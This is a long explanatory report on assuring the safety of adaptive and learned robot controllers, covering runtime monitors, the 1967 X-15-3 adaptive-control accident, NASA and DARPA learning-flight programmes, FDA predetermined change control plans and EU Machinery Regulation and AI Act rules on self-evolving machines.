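The bet size, λ, is never negative and depends only on earlier steps. If λ is 5 and B rises from 0.10 to 0.12, the score grows by 10%. When the barrier is valid, the score does not grow on average, so setting the alarm at a score of 20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per run, however long the run lasts.

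Cao and colleagues checked the false-alarm limit on two small mathematical systems with valid barriers, and false alarms stayed below the limit. They then tested two invalid barriers in a million simulated runs each. One had been valid until they added a disturbance to the system, and the other was a neural network that had never been valid.

In the robot test, π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, controlled a simulated arm that had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. The test used six faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force. Each task was run from ten starting positions with each fault, for a total of 180 faulty runs. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. When the alarm went off, the arm stopped and locked its brakes.

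Cao and colleagues used a different repair in each test. They retrained the barrier for the system with the added disturbance, and retrained the barrier and the controller together for the system with the faulty network. For the arm, they used the recorded runs to correct the policy's commands.

| Test | Measure | No intervention | Stop at the alarm | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System with added disturbance | Runs with an alarm | 47.27% | 47.27% | 0% |
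| | Unsafe runs | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| System with a faulty learned barrier | Unsafe runs | 42.88% | 22.69% | 0.04% |
| Simulated robot arm | Runs with an alarm | 76.11% | 76.11% | 18.33% |
| | Unsafe runs | 46.11% | 10.56% | 0.56% |
| | Tasks completed | 6.67% | 5.56% | 56.11% |

Stopping the arm at the alarm cut its unsafe runs from 83 to 19. But under some faults, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up for an alarm. A robot would still need a hard limit on its workspace for these cases. The system with the added disturbance raised alarms in almost half of its runs, although none became unsafe. An alarm means the evidence no longer supports the barrier, which may happen long before there is any danger, or when there is none.

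The arm's results also depended on the alarm threshold, which Cao and colleagues lowered early in each run. With the standard threshold, 22.22% of the faulty runs were still unsafe after the stop. Lowering the threshold raised the maximum false-alarm rate under their formula from 10% of runs to about 27%, but no fault-free run set off an alarm.

The false-alarm limit applies to each run separately, so false alarms add up across a fleet. If each of the warehouse company's 240,000 daily lifts counted as a run, a 5% limit would permit up to 12,000 false alarms a day. To expect no more than one a day, the company would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 240,000. A steadily growing score would take about four times as long to reach the new threshold, so the monitor would miss more fast failures.

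A safety case could make little use of the figures after repair, although they are the most impressive in the table. The corrected policy was tested on the same six faults from the same starting positions, so the results don't show how it would cope with a different fault. It is also a new policy, so the company would have to approve it like any other update.

### A person the sensors miss

The stopping calculation assumes the distance to the person is known, but a real monitor has only an estimate from its sensors. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a plane whose cameras watch for vehicles on the runway. The paper's monitor learns a range for the probability of each way the situation could develop, then uses the most pessimistic values in those ranges. It is designed to overestimate risk relative to the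 best judgement anyone could make from the same observations, but that judgement can also be wrong. For example, if a parked forklift hides a worker from the scanner, the calculated h stays large and the filter lets the robot speed up.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest placing less trust in learned perception by combining different systems, adding layers of defence and dividing the operating domain into much smaller ones. The warehouse could mount cameras above the aisles, where a forklift is less likely to block the view. It could also have the robots assume that somebody is behind every blind corner. If a person might step out 0.6 metres ahead, a robot with the original braking can pass at no more than 1.39 metres a second. This rule works without detecting anyone, but it slows deliveries at every blind corner and needs an accurate map of those corners.

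### A permitted movement with a harmful meaning

A hospital robot could hand a patient the wrong tablets while moving slowly, staying within its permitted space and releasing the box gently, just as it would with the right ones. No function of distance, speed and force can distinguish the two cases, because the harm comes from what is in the box. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes the general point that dependable control cannot determine whether a goal is appropriate or authorised.

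Barez (2026) notes in the opinion article *AI robots can go rogue* that the same motion of pouring from a kettle can fill a mug or scald a child's hand. Barez calls for safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right, including an emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. EU machinery law likewise limits the task and movement space of machines with self-evolving behaviour. No-entry zones could protect the child if the robot can locate the hand, because keeping a kettle away from a hand is a matter of distance. But they can't protect the patient, because the robot has to reach into the patient's space to hand over any tablets.

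Designers can sometimes replace a judgment about what an action means with a condition that a simple device can check. Sha mentions pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers after surgery. Nobody can verify a patient's requests, but the pump can cap the dose at a set limit. For the tablets, the gripper could stay closed until a scanner matched the barcode on the box with the one on the patient's wristband. Designers have to foresee each hazard and build a check for it, which is practical for a robot with ten tasks but not for one that accepts any spoken request.

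An open-ended robot would probably need another model to judge what its actions mean. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognise dangers of this kind. Benchmarks can help developers choose between models, and a poor result would be good evidence against relying on a model. A good result is much weaker evidence than that required for a rated safety function. At performance level d, such a function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. Suppose a hospital's robots receive 10,000 requests a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. A model that catches 99% of the dangerous requests would let one through about every ten days.

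### A humanoid that falls when its power is cut

A wheeled robot can brake, cut its power and stay where it is, but a two-legged humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. A 1.7-metre humanoid can hit a person standing 1.7 metres from its feet, so a safe distance of 0.675 metres would grow to almost 2.4 metres if the stop ended in a fall.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the fallback often has to bring the machine to a state where it can remain safely. A car can stop, but an aeroplane may have to fly in circles. A standing humanoid is closer to the aeroplane because it needs constant small corrections to stay upright. Kneeling or sitting would be a better end state, but the robot has to get there under control. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends a "minimum-risk transition" that depends on the task.

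During an emergency stop, the robot's motors, sensors and balance software must keep working for the seconds it takes to kneel, even after the fault that triggered the stop. Balance is therefore a safety function, and the safety case needs evidence of how often it fails. If a knee motor has broken, the robot may be unable to lower itself under control, and the only remaining protection is to keep people out of reach. Adaptation can also make kneeling unsafe. If the robot learns to carry boxes higher, its centre of mass rises, and a kneeling routine that engineers tested with low boxes may tip it over.

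ISO 25785-1 is meant to set safety requirements for industrial robots that have to balance actively. NVIDIA says it is contributing to the standard, which suggests that the text was still in preparation when the company launched Halos for Robotics, its robot safety platform. A manufacturer that cites the standard should therefore say which draft or edition it followed.

NVIDIA presents Halos as a complete set of safety hardware and software. It says the platform's computer, IGX Thor, contains a "safety island" with its own power and clocks, physically isolated from the part that runs AI models. If so, the design helps with Sha's first requirement, that faults in unverified software must not corrupt the trusted part. NVIDIA also describes the island as capable of SIL 3, the second-highest grade in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. That grade applies to the island,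 but a finished safety function also depends on the robot's sensors, software and motors.

NVIDIA says Agility is building IGX Thor and the Halos software into the system that its humanoid robot, Digit, uses to detect people. Earlier detection would give a humanoid more time to slow down or kneel, but it wouldn't keep the robot upright after a power failure.

A learned person detector or balance controller makes AI part of the safety function, a use that ISO/IEC TS 22440 addresses. NVIDIA, which says it leads the work, calls the document "an emerging standard", so manufacturers can't yet treat it as settled. NVIDIA also sells hardware to the manufacturers that would apply the standard, which is a reason to look for independent assessments of its products. For now, a safety case has to state how much it relies on each learned component. If a conventional scanner can stop the robot in time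 without the learned detector, the manufacturer can update the detector without revising the argument about collisions. If the stop depends on the detector, every new version needs evidence of how often it misses people.

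## Adaptive controllers in flight

Few robot makers yet have years of operating experience with a controller that changes itself, but aviation has a longer record. Test pilots were flying such controllers by 1958, and investigators have studied in detail the one accident that killed a pilot.

### How a controller adjusts itself

A controller's gain is how strongly it reacts to an error. Aircraft need different gains in different conditions, because a tail movement that turns a jet sharply in dense air does almost nothing at the edge of space. With gain scheduling, engineers can calculate a table of gains in advance, and the controller looks up the one it needs. An adaptive controller compares the response the pilot asked for with the aircraft's actual response and adjusts its gains according to the difference.

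Suppose that an error x in the angle of an aircraft's nose grows by itself at a rate a, which nobody knows exactly, and that the controller pushes back with gain k:

rate of change of x = ax − kx.

A simple adaptive rule raises the gain for as long as there is an error, at a speed set by a positive number γ:

rate of change of k = γx².

To prove that this works, pick any gain k* larger than a, and define

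V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

The two equations above imply that V changes at the rate −(k* − a)x², which is never positive. V therefore can't grow, so the error and the gain stay bounded. A further step shows that the error converges to zero, even though the controller never determines the value of a.

The proof holds only for a machine that obeys the first equation, and real machines depart from it in several ways. Take a as 1 per second:

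- If the tail can correct the nose by at most 5 degrees a second, an error above 5 degrees grows faster than any gain can reduce it.
- If each correction arrives 0.1 seconds late, a gain above about 15 per second makes the nose swing back and forth in growing oscillations.
- Because x² is never negative, sensor noise alone pushes the gain up. With noise of 0.1 degrees and γ set to 1, the gain climbs from 5 to 15 in about 17 minutes, even if the aircraft is flying perfectly.

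Engineers also leave some of the machine's behaviour out of their equations. Gibson and Annaswamy, for instance, designed an adaptive controller as if the vehicle's structure were rigid, then tested it with flexing and time delays included. Theorists have extended the proofs to more realistic machines, but with new conditions. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky guarantee bounded behaviour if the commands change slowly enough. But commands change quickly when a pilot recovers from a spin or a robot avoids someone who has stepped into its path.

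### The MH-96 on the X-15

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space from 1959 to 1968. In two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the gains. The third, X-15-3, had Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive controller. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how it worked. A simple model turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation. In pitch, the aircraft was meant to reach about 63% of the commanded rate in half a second. The controller multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rates by a gain and sent the result to the tail surfaces.

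The designers of the X-15's adaptive controller wanted its gain as high as possible, so they had it raise the gain until the system was close to instability. A filter picked out oscillations at the frequency where instability would first appear. The gain rose while these oscillations stayed below a set size and fell when they exceeded it. No stability proof supported this scheme. The evidence came from computer studies, flights on an F-101 fighter, and a ground simulator that connected the real electronics to a full-size copy of the X-15's controls.

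The simulator exposed problems that had not appeared in the F-101 flights. The X-15's control linkages had more slack than the F-101's, which hid small oscillations, so the gain could drift far above its safe value before anything shook. Engineers also knew from an earlier flight that even a controller with lower gains could make the tail vibrate. They added a filter to block that vibration, but the filter delayed the signal, which caused new oscillations. They eventually had to lower the whole range of gains.

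The MH-96 was most useful during reentry, where it damped the aircraft's swings before the air became dense. Elsewhere, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system. They came to trust it, and one wrote that it left him time for "sightseeing". But it compensated so well that it concealed faults, and pilots noticed only one of the ten electronic failures that occurred in 65 flights.

### The loss of X-15-3

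On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams piloted X-15-3 on its 65th flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the sequence of events to the second.

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | The motor of an experiment on the wing tip starts arcing, which disturbs the aircraft's electrical system until 3 min 46 s. |
| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports warning lights for the flight computer and instruments. |
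| 1 min 33 s | He begins a planned rocking of the wings, which goes beyond the specified angles. The nose starts to drift right. |
| 2 min 21 s | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers. |
| 2 min 58 s | He takes direct control of the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. |
| 3 min 18 s | Ground control tells him that he is a little high but in "real good shape". |
| 3 min 54 s | Adams reports a spin. |
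| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive. |
| 4 min 30 s | The MH-96 starts driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. |
| 4 min 47 s | The aircraft begins to break up. |

The MH-96 could set its gain too high or too low. Electrical noise could resemble an oscillation and push the gain too low. NASA describes a flight on which this made control so poor that the pilot took over the steering rockets by hand. The gain also determined when those rockets switched on automatically, so an erroneous drop in gain could switch them off. This is probably why Barshi and colleagues describe the rockets as intermittent while Adams was rocking the wings.

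The gain could also climb too high, because very large signals swamped the small ones that the filter was meant to detect. The controller then commanded movements faster than the tail's limit of 26 degrees a second, and the resulting lag kept the oscillation going. The same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so a large pitch command could leave no capacity for roll control. NASA records two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, and says that saturation also caused the loss of control after Adams's spin.

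People and instruments also contributed. Adams's main attitude display had two modes, and his control inputs suggest that he mistook one for the other. He also apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the final oscillation. The data reaching the ground became erratic within a minute of launch, and a member of the ground team reported a control problem, but the flight controller kept reassuring Adams. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear. Managers had not required environmental tests of the wing-tip experiment because they didn't class it as "flight critical".

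Official accounts differ on the cause. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* names the electrical fault as the initiating event, while Edwards Air Force Base's photo caption *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that blames "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". Both can be right, since the arcing started the trouble and the controller's oscillation produced the loads that broke the aircraft. NASA later borrowed concepts from the X-15's controller for its design of the Space Launch System rocket.

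The 64 earlier flights were weaker evidence than they may have seemed. An average X-15 flight lasted about 12 minutes after release, so the 64 flights totaled roughly 13 hours over six years. By the zero-failure rule, 64 flights without a fatal accident show with 95% confidence only that the fatal accident rate was below about 1 in 21 flights. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the Flight 3-65 accident the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control. How reassuring that is depends on how much such vehicles have flown.

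### Replaying the accident with a modern controller

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) asked what a controller with a stability proof would have done. Their 2008 conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, details an earlier version of the analysis. They modeled the X-15 on a computer, reconstructed the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight.

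The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading with the MH-96, then spun and dived, much as the real one had. It completed the flight with the modern controller, although the tail surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits. This controller started from gains calculated for ten points along the planned flight path and added adaptive corrections. Unlike the MH-96, it also identified the error caused by an actuator reaching its limit and adapted only to the remaining error.

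Dydek and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. They chose the size and form of the fault themselves and kept it constant, whereas the real arcing was noise that stopped eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. Their simulation also didn't include a pilot reading a misleading display. Their proof covers limits on how far the tail surfaces can move, but NASA's explanation of the oscillation depends on how fast they can move. The simulation is good evidence that the modern design handles a partly failed tail surface better than the MH-96 did. Showing that it would have saved Adams would require a test that includes the noise, the limit on how fast the tail surfaces can move, and the pilot's actions.

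### Learning in flight on NASA's F-15

NASA returned to adaptive flight control with the Intelligent Flight Control System, a programme that put neural networks into a heavily modified F-15. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes software that stored measurements of the aircraft's response and used them to adjust the control gains. In 2006, the network learned during flights. It responded to the difference between the aircraft's desired and actual motion, so it did not need to identify what had broken.

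The engineers simulated two kinds of damage through the flight control system. In one, they froze one of the stabilators, the moving tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced only half the expected effect and tended to roll the aircraft. In the other, they changed the signals to the canards, small wings near the nose, to make the aircraft less stable. Pilots flew in formation and tracked another aircraft, with and without the network, and rated the handling on a standard scale. The aim was to improve the rating by one full level during a simulated failure.

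The damage was simulated, so the aircraft itself remained sound. According to a NASA fact sheet, the tests would take place within a restricted range of speeds and altitudes. The system could also disengage for safety. Bosworth reports in a summary of the flights that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs. The network's weights moved in the right direction, and neither turbulence nor sensor noise disrupted the learning. The simulated loss of stability was milder than planned because the real aircraft was more stable than its mathematical model.

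The result with the frozen stabilator was more troubling, because adaptation introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and amplify each other. Bosworth attributes this to the pilot and the system adapting to each other at the same time, a situation that the proof in the simple example does not cover. The flights therefore supported learning within narrow limits, with a test pilot on board, and gave the engineers a reason to redesign the network.

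### Learned agents on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, has since flown a different kind of learned controller. DARPA, the American military research agency, reported in 2024 that between December 2022 and September 2023 its teams made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The flights included mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots on board could switch the controller off, but according to DARPA they did not need to during the dogfights.

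Developers trained these agents on the ground and changed them between flights, so the programme is evidence about frequent updates rather than learning in service. The warehouse company's four-weekly releases are more like this programme than the MH-96. But 21 flights would be a small sample even if the software had stayed the same throughout. They mainly show that a team can revise learned software quickly when trained pilots and independent limits can prevent a new version from causing an accident.

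### What civil regulators accept

Civil regulators have been more cautious about learning in service. In a 2024 roadmap on AI safety, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separated the safety assurance of "learned" AI from that of "learning" AI. Learned AI is fixed when it enters service, while learning AI continues to change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) went further and limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that developers train and freeze before approval. Neither document gives manufacturers a detailed route to approval for a model that keeps learning in passenger service.

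The flight record supports caution about adaptive controllers. The X-15 and F-15 programmes showed that adaptation can help when an aircraft's response changes, but both involved test pilots and short flights, and neither came close to producing the evidence that airliners need. A frozen model at least gives assessors one version to test, although the machine and its surroundings can still change.

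### Robots among untrained people

For a robot maker, the failures that X-15 pilots never noticed may be the most useful part of this history. Suppose a warehouse robot raises its grip force from 40 to 60 newtons as its gripper pads wear smooth. It drops no more boxes than before, so the drop count doesn't reveal the wear until the motor reaches its limit of 80 newtons and boxes begin to fall. An operator who tracks the grip setting will see the wear weeks earlier. The robot should also stop adapting while the motor is at its limit, because the error it measures then no longer shows whether the setting is right.

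Adams's flight also shows the danger of relying on a safeguard that someone must remember to use. He was an experienced test pilot, yet under a very heavy workload he apparently left the adaptive controller on. A warehouse worker with a box sliding towards them can't be expected to find the menu that turns adaptation off. The robot has to return automatically to fixed, tested settings when its measurements become unreliable, and engineers have to check that those settings suit the load it is carrying. They also need to test any accessory that shares the robot's power supply, even one with no safety function.

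Warehouse robots and staff could fall into an oscillation like the F-15's. If a robot learns to slow down when people hesitate, and people hesitate because they can't tell what the robot will do, both may keep stopping and starting in a narrow aisle. Replayed recordings wouldn't reveal this, so the company would need supervised trials with staff, including some who have never worked near the robots.

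Other parts of the aviation evidence apply poorly to robots. X-15 pilots rehearsed on a simulator and accepted the risks of experimental flight, but a visitor to a warehouse has done neither. However, a wheeled robot can usually stop when its controller goes wrong, which Adams could not do in flight.

The adaptive part of the MH-96 was also far simpler than a learned policy. It had one adjustable gain for each axis, which engineers could plot against the value at which the aircraft would start to oscillate. They knew exactly what response they wanted, so the controller could measure its error many times a second. Grip force and driving speed can be treated in much the same way, with a fixed range for each and a test at both ends. Nobody can draw such a plot for the millions of weights in a policy, or write down the desired response to every object on a shelf. A manufacturer that relies on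 the flight evidence should therefore let only a few settings like grip force and driving speed change on the robot, and change the policy's weights only through a tested release.

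## Approving changes before they happen

Even if a robot maker lets only a few settings change on the robot and changes the learned policy only through tested releases, the warehouse fleet still gets 13 new policies a year. A full assessment of each could take longer than the four weeks it is in use. A regulator can avoid this problem by approving future changes in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes it wants to make, sets limits on them, and commits to a test each must pass. The regulator reviews these commitments together with the original product, and the manufacturer can then make any change that meets them without applying again.

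The regulator approves such a plan before version 8 exists, so nobody can examine that version. The approval can only be as good as the plan's limits and test, and someone has to check later that the manufacturer kept to them.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The most developed scheme of this kind covers medical devices in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the "predetermined change control plan" in a discussion paper in 2019, and federal law now provides for it. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. It replaced the FDA's edition of December 2024, which names the three parts of a plan:

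- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. The guidance recommends keeping the number limited, as the regulatory expert Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes of the 2024 edition.
- The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change. It covers the handling of data, retraining, the evaluation of performance, and the way updates reach users.
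- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The manufacturer can add only the functions covered by the description, even if others would pass the protocol's tests. Those tests rule out retrained models that perform badly. The impact assessment covers how a change could affect the rest of the device. For instance, a model that learns to recognise a new object might get worse at recognising old ones.

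The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. An authorised plan has legal force. If a device is changed in a way that departs from the plan and could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer must make a new submission, and selling the changed device without one is an offence.

### A surgical robot with an approved plan

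In a letter of 27 June 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared Moon Surgical's Maestro surgical robot together with a change control plan for its ScoPilot feature. Maestro has two motorised arms that hold the camera and instruments during keyhole surgery. ScoPilot uses a learned model to recognise instruments in the camera's video. When the surgeon asks, the robot moves the camera to follow a chosen instrument. The trade site Surgical Robotics Technology describes ScoPilot as physical AI.

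The plan permits two changes. Moon may retrain the model on new data to recognise existing instrument types more accurately and across more brands. Moon may also add one new instrument type, the cautery hook, which surgeons use to cut and seal tissue with heat. Each new version must go through the same tests as the original model and meet equivalent performance requirements. Users receive a release note and a new manual, and a Moon employee installs the software.

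For the original model, the company used a separate set of test videos that included brands absent from the training data. It measured what share of the model's detections were correct and what share of the instruments the model found. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to meet the specification. This rule is sensible because a small test produces a wide interval, which makes it harder to pass. But the FDA's public summary omits the numerical requirements, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are.

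The Maestro plan shows that a regulator will approve retraining in advance for a robot that moves inside a patient's body, but the approval is narrow. The permitted changes affect what the robot recognises, not its limits on speed, acceleration and torque or the brakes that engage if the power fails. A surgeon also watches the robot throughout, and the plan doesn't allow Maestro to learn during operations. Its installation rule would be hard to copy in a warehouse, where 13 releases a year on 500 robots would mean 6,500 installations.

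### A plan for the 500 robots

A short plan for the warehouse fleet could follow the same pattern.

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | The developer may retrain the policy to handle new kinds of cardboard packaging, for single boxes of up to 15 kilograms. |
| Excluded change | No update may let a robot carry two boxes at once. |
| Acceptance test | In a test hall, robots running the new version complete 30,000 lifts without a drop, using a stated mix of new, old and damp cartons. They also pass every scenario based on a past incident, and stop within 0.675 metres from 1.5 metres a second with the heaviest permitted box. |
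| Rollback rule | If the fleet drops more than 40 boxes in a day, the operator restores the previous version on every robot before work starts the next day. If the new policy contributes to an injury, the operator halts the fleet at once. |

The plan excludes carrying two boxes because the heavier load weakens the robot's braking, and counting dropped boxes wouldn't detect that. The developer can still apply to make this change, but it would need its own assessment.

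A version that drops exactly one box in 10,000, the highest rate the safety case allows, has only a 5% chance of passing the lifting test. But if the developer could repeat the test after each failure, that version would have a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. The plan should therefore require the developer to report every failed test, find the cause, and change the policy before trying again.

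The rollback threshold has to allow for chance. A fleet that averages the permitted 24 drops a day would exceed 40 only about once in three years, but a fleet whose drop rate had tripled would almost certainly exceed 40 on the first day.

Anyone writing an impact assessment would have to acknowledge that these tests provide little evidence about serious injuries. The plan relies on the speed and distance limits to protect against such injuries, so it should also prohibit updates that change the controls enforcing those limits.

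### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has no equivalent of the FDA's approved plan. It sets safety requirements for the design of machines, and most manufacturers assess their own products against them. It will replace a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027.

According to a European Parliament summary, products in the six categories in Annex I, Part A, must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. Two of the categories concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in system.

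The words "safety functions" greatly narrow these categories. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. In the warehouse, a scanner that stops the robot for people performs a safety function. The learned policy that picks up boxes does not, even though it could injure someone by dropping one. If the fleet uses a conventional scanner and stop circuit, its learned policy won't by itself trigger a compulsory outside assessment, but replacing the scanner with a learned person detector may.

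Annex III sets the requirements for the machine itself, and its section 1.2.1 covers control systems. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A robot may therefore adjust its grip within a safe range, but it may not learn to exceed a speed limit that protects people.

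Machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy have further requirements:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Where software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

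A log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale must also remain available for five years after each upload. An investigator could use it to work out which version was running when someone got hurt. The log may not cover changes to the warehouse robots' grip, because the learned policy and its settings don't count as safety software if they perform no safety function. The company would have to log those changes for its own safety case.

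The limit on task and movement space supports the envelope claim in that safety case, but how much it restricts the robot depends on how the manufacturer defines the task. "Move single boxes of up to 15 kilograms between marked shelves" excludes a great deal, while "Handle objects in a warehouse" would permit almost anything a robot with a foundation model might attempt.

### Two readings of "self-evolving"

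The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning in service, or any system produced by machine learning, including one that no longer learns.

| System on the robot | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen learned detector that stops the robot for people | No compulsory outside assessment | Compulsory outside assessment |
| The same detector, retraining itself in service | Compulsory outside assessment | Compulsory outside assessment |
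| Frozen policy that lifts boxes, with a conventional scanner and stop | No outside assessment, and no special limit on task and movement space | No outside assessment, but the special limit applies |
| Policy that learns to adjust its grip in service, with a conventional scanner and stop | No outside assessment, but the special limit applies | No outside assessment, but the special limit applies |

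Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues for the wide reading because, in its view, the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from how a system was trained, whether or not training continues. It applies this reasoning even to a policy that developers trained by reinforcement learning and then froze. Intertek sells assessments of machinery and AI, so the wide reading would bring it business. It also doesn't name the experts whose interpretations it relies on.

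The wording favours the narrow reading, because a model whose weights never change has not evolved by itself since it was sold. Annex III also requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of self-evolving behaviour during the machine's life, which would have little meaning for a frozen detector.

The regulation's criteria are better evidence for the wide reading than the views of Intertek's unnamed experts. Under Article 6(7), a category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if, among other possible reasons, no harmonised standards cover the relevant requirements or the methods for assessing its risk are uncertain. Both can be true of a frozen neural network that detects people, so a legislator worried about these problems would have little reason to exempt it.

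Fleet updates fall between the two. Each version of a detector may be frozen, but the robot gets a new version every four weeks. "Self-evolving" seems the wrong word for a change that a developer makes, but the wide reading would cover the detector anyway.

The European Commission has not yet settled the question. Draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), held in April, describe guidance on AI as pending and confirm that the planned guide to the Machinery Regulation will not be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a software vendor's running account of the work, reports that the expert group approved the first four chapters on 5 November 2026. These cover protection against corruption of control systems, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. The editors had not yet agreed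 on a draft about AI in safety functions.

A manufacturer with a frozen person detector therefore has to decide whether to plan for an outside assessment before the law applies in January. Planning for one is safer, because the manufacturer could otherwise learn after selling the robots that a market authority or court prefers the wide reading.

### When a modification is substantial

The Machinery Regulation also determines when a change after sale requires a new assessment. Under the European Union's definition, a physical or digital modification is "substantial" only if it meets all of these conditions:

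- The manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- As a result, the machine needs either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for it, including the assessment. An operator that modifies its own robots could therefore become their manufacturer in law.

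Suppose an unplanned update lets the warehouse robots carry two boxes. The heavier load weakens their braking and increases the risk to people in the aisles, so engineers add a load sensor that makes the safety controls lower the speed. That would be a substantial modification. An unplanned update that taught a humanoid to carry boxes higher would also be one if the robot then needed extra measures to stop it tipping over.

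Suppose that version 8 grips damp cartons more loosely and drops ten times as many. The risk has increased, but the remedy is to retrain the policy or restore version 7, and neither adds a guard or makes the robot more stable. The definition's wording therefore probably doesn't cover this update, even if nobody foresaw the looser grip. This is a serious gap for learned policies, because the definition focuses on hazards that engineers fix with hardware. Other duties still apply, since a manufacturer may not leave an unsafe product on the market, but the definition gives the warehouse company no reason to reassess each policy.

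The first condition creates a different problem because a manufacturer that assesses its own robots under the Machinery Regulation also decides what it has foreseen, whereas the FDA reviews a plan before a manufacturer can rely on it. The robot manufacturer could write "we will improve the policy through regular updates" in its technical file and later claim that it had planned every release. The claim would be weak unless the original risk assessment covered the effects of those updates, but an authority might examine that assessment only after an accident.

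On-board learning fits the definition worst. A modification "by digital means" could include one that the robot makes to itself, but the duty to reassess falls on the person who carries out the modification. When a robot tunes itself into an unsafe state, both the manufacturer who designed the learning and the operator who supplied the experience have contributed to the change. The safety case should name one of them as responsible for deciding when the robot needs a new assessment.

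### The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to the American idea. Under Article 3(23), as adopted, a change to an AI system after sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alters its intended purpose. The looser grip could meet this definition if the policy were a high-risk system, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the machine needs new guards.

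Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, with an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system or its performance is not substantial if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A robot maker could have used this provision much as Moon used its plan.

That route is no longer directly available for machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a limited set of the Act's provisions now applies to AI-enabled machinery, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*,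 by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that the Commission must add the requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. It must do so through a delegated act, a detailed rule that the Commission adopts under powers given by Parliament and the Council, either of which can block it.

It is unclear whether the new rules will include an equivalent of Article 43(4), because that provision governs when a provider must repeat an assessment, while the Commission's task is to carry over requirements for the systems themselves. Until the Commission acts, the relevant definition of substantial modification for the warehouse company is the one in the Machinery Regulation.

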